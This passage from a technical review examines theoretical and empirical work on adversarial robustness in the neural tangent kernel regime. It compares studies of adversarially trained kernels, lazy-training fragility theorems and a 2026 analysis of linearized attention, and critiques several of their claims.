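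Loo and colleagues also trained the actual network instead of its linear approximation, starting from the kernel after ten epochs of adversarial training and again subtracting the initial output. At a very low learning rate, the kernel moved by a distance of only 0.014, and clean accuracy was almost the same as with the frozen kernel. But robust accuracy was 44.99%, compared with 62.09% for the frozen kernel. Either the robustness is easily lost when the kernel moves slightly, or the linear approximation makes PGD less effective. A stronger set of attacks could help distinguish these explanations.

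The pattern was similar at a budget of 8/255. A classifier built on the adversarial kernel and trained without attacks reached 49.15%, compared with 35.80% for ordinary adversarial training and 32.29% for a classifier built on the standard kernel.

### Where the two studies differ

Loo and colleagues found that the kernel came close to its final form within about 30 epochs under both standard and adversarial training, so their results don't clearly confirm that it settles much earlier under adversarial training. They also found that a larger perturbation budget made the adversarial kernel take longer to settle.

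They measured how widely a kernel spreads over its eigenvectors by its effective rank, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i)$, where $p_i$ is eigenvalue $i$ divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. The effective rank is close to 1 if one eigenvalue dominates and $n$ if all $n$ are equal. Adversarial training gave a higher effective rank than standard training, which seems to conflict with the greater concentration that Tsilivis and Kempe report.

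But both measures can rise together, as two hypothetical kernels with 250 eigenvalues show.

| Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Share of squares in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 equal to 1, the rest zero | 40 | 50% |
| 20 equal to 1, the rest 0.1 | 147 | 90% |

The many small eigenvalues in the second kernel raise its effective rank but add little to the sum of squares. Adversarial training could therefore both strengthen the top eigenvectors and leave a long tail of weak ones. The two groups used different networks, so the difference could also come from the architecture.

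Loo and colleagues also visualized the top four eigenvectors of each kernel by searching for images whose weight gradients pointed along them. The images looked like noise for the untrained network. After standard training they contained some edges but were mostly hard to interpret, and after adversarial training they resembled particular classes. Tsilivis and Kempe could interpret some top features of untrained kernels, but they used a different method, based on pixel gradients on a real photograph. Neither method measures whether a feature is robust.

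### Does the kernel regime itself cause fragility?

A network might be fragile simply because its weights stay close to their random starting values. Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, prove this for two-layer ReLU networks with $m$ hidden units and $d$-dimensional inputs of length 1. They assume that the initial first-layer weights have variance 1 and that each hidden unit's weight vector stays within a constant divided by $\sqrt m$ of its starting value. For any given input, a single gradient step on the input, with a length of order $1/\sqrt d$, is then very likely to flip the answer of every network in this range. The theorem applies however the network is trained, including by adversarial training, as long as the weights stay in this range.

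This is because random weights make the output steep. For an input of length 1, the initial output is typically about 0.71 in size, and its gradient length is about $\sqrt{d/2}$, or 39 for CIFAR-10. A step of $0.71/39\approx0.018$ can therefore change the sign. At the scale of a typical CIFAR-10 picture, this step corresponds to the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Lazy training hardly reduces the steepness, because it switches only about $\sqrt m$ of the $m$ hidden units on or off.

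The theorem requires a width of at least $d^{2.4}$ and at most a constant times $\exp(d^{0.24})$. For MNIST, $d^{2.4}$ is about 9 million and $\exp(d^{0.24})$ is about 140, so no width qualifies unless the constant is larger than 60,000.

The experiments are therefore better evidence for small images. Wang and colleagues trained networks to separate the digits 0 and 1, and the smallest successful perturbation shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt d$. They then used adversarial training with a fixed perturbation size of 0.2 and limited how far each hidden unit's weights could move. Robust accuracy under PGD was zero when this limit was below about $25/\sqrt m$ and 100% when it was just above. With 1,000 hidden units, that threshold is 0.79, only about 3% of a weight vector's initial length of 28. Robustness on this easy task therefore required only a small movement of the weights, though a larger one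 than the theorem allows.

This theorem doesn't explain the fragility that Tsilivis and Kempe measured. They used initial weights 100 times smaller, which makes the initial output 100 times less steep, and subtracted that output before comparing the network with its kernel. The features in their account come from the labels, while the fragility in the theorem comes from the random initial weights.

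In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) tried to separate these two sources. They studied regression with unlimited data, normally distributed inputs and a quadratic target. They measured sensitivity as the average squared length of the output's gradient, relative to the same quantity for the target. They measured test error relative to the error from always predicting zero.

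For fully trained networks with a squared activation, the test error and the sensitivity add up to 1 in the limit of many inputs and hidden units. The same holds for very wide networks that train only their output layer, and for the NTK model when the target treats all directions equally. More accurate models are therefore more sensitive both inside and outside the kernel regime, but none of them is more sensitive than the function it is learning. This trade-off appears as the width or the choice of random weights changes, not over the course of training.

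Dohmatob and Bietti then added the random initial output back to the NTK model. According to their Theorem 6.2, this leaves the average test error unchanged but adds the initial network's full sensitivity. The theorem is hard to reconcile with their definition of the model. With a squared activation, changes in the first-layer weights can produce any term of the form $(x\cdot w_j)(x\cdot a_j)$, and the initial output is a sum of such terms. A least-squares fit on unlimited data would therefore cancel it completely, so the sensitivity should not change either. With limited data, training can cancel the initial output on the training pictures but generally not elsewhere, as Lee and colleagues' formula shows, so added fragility is more plausible in that case.

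In *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023) show that the kernel regime doesn't always produce fragility. They define sensitivity at a test input $z$ as $\|z\|\,\|\nabla_z f(z)\|$. In a robust model, sensitivity stays bounded as the numbers of inputs and training examples grow.

Two models that fit $N$ training examples exactly can differ in how sensitive they are to small input changes. In the random-features model, where only the output layer is trained, the sensitivity grows at least as fast as $N^{1/6}$, however wide the network is. This holds for a broad class of activations that excludes even functions such as $x^2$. In the neural tangent kernel (NTK) model with an even activation, the sensitivity is at most of order $\sqrt{Nd/p}$, where $d$ is the input dimension and $p$ is the number of parameters. If only the first layer is trained and it has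 $k$ hidden units, then $p=kd$ and the bound becomes $\sqrt{N/k}$. Up to constants, this model is therefore robust once it has as many hidden units as training examples, which is 50,000 for CIFAR-10.

This is compatible with the theorem of Wang and colleagues because the assumptions differ. Bombari and colleagues start from a model whose output is zero everywhere, so there is no steep random function that could persist through training. Their result also requires an even activation function, and ReLU is not even.

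Fitting noise is another source of fragility. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) analyses this effect in linear models and in two-layer networks in the kernel regime. In the two-layer networks, fragility depends on the random initialization, the activation, the width and the noise. None of these theorems establishes whether training fits robust features first.

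### Can the account reach transformers?

Transformers use attention, which combines parts of the input according to how similar they are. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (Minoza, Medina and Ibañez, 2026) studies a simplified attention layer followed by a two-layer ReLU network. If the rows of $X$ are the training pictures, scaled to length 1, the layer replaces $X$ with $XX^\top X$. This changes the matrix of inner products between the pictures from $G=XX^\top$ to $G^3$.

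The layer therefore cubes every eigenvalue, and so also cubes the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest positive one. Minoza and colleagues conclude that, for $n$ images, the network can approach its infinite-width kernel only if its width is at least of order $\kappa^6 n\log n$. They measured $\kappa$ at about 1,200 for MNIST and 8,700 for CIFAR-10, which gives widths above $10^{24}$ and $10^{29}$.

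The proof doesn't support such a strong conclusion. It puts an upper limit on the distance between the finite and infinite kernels, which shows that these widths are sufficient but doesn't show they are necessary. It also covers only the kernel before training, not how far it moves afterwards.

The experiments are mixed as well. On CIFAR-10, the distance between the trained attention model's predictions and those of its infinite-width kernel rose from 3.7 to 12.6 as the width grew from 16 to 4,096. For a plain ReLU network, the distance fell from 246.2 to 56.9, so the attention model was still closer to its limit at the largest width. But when Minoza and colleagues compared the kernels themselves by cosine distance, the attention model's kernel approached its limit as the width grew.

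The widths are enormous because the bound requires accuracy even along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. To determine which features training fits first, we need accuracy mainly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Relative to the largest eigenvalue, the same bound gives an error of order $\sqrt{n\log n/m}$, without the factor $\kappa^6$. For CIFAR-10, $n\log n$ is about 540,000, so the necessary width would still be large but far below $10^{29}$.

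If the kernel did stay fixed, cubing the eigenvalues would increase the differences in how long components take to fit. Under a linear kernel, a component with a hundredth of another's eigenvalue would take a million times as long to fit, instead of 100 times as long.

The layer also differs from attention in a vision transformer, which compares patches within one picture. This layer compares whole training pictures with one another and has no trainable weights. Minoza and colleagues argue that their result extends to trainable projections, but in their tests standard softmax attention mapped all the pictures to nearly the same direction, which left a kernel with only one useful eigenvector.

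The equation for a moving kernel applies to transformers too, because it requires only the gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights. But Minoza and colleagues used attacks to test how the estimated influence of training pictures changes. They did not test whether predictions on test pictures withstand the attacks, so their results don't show whether a transformer's top eigenvectors give robust features.
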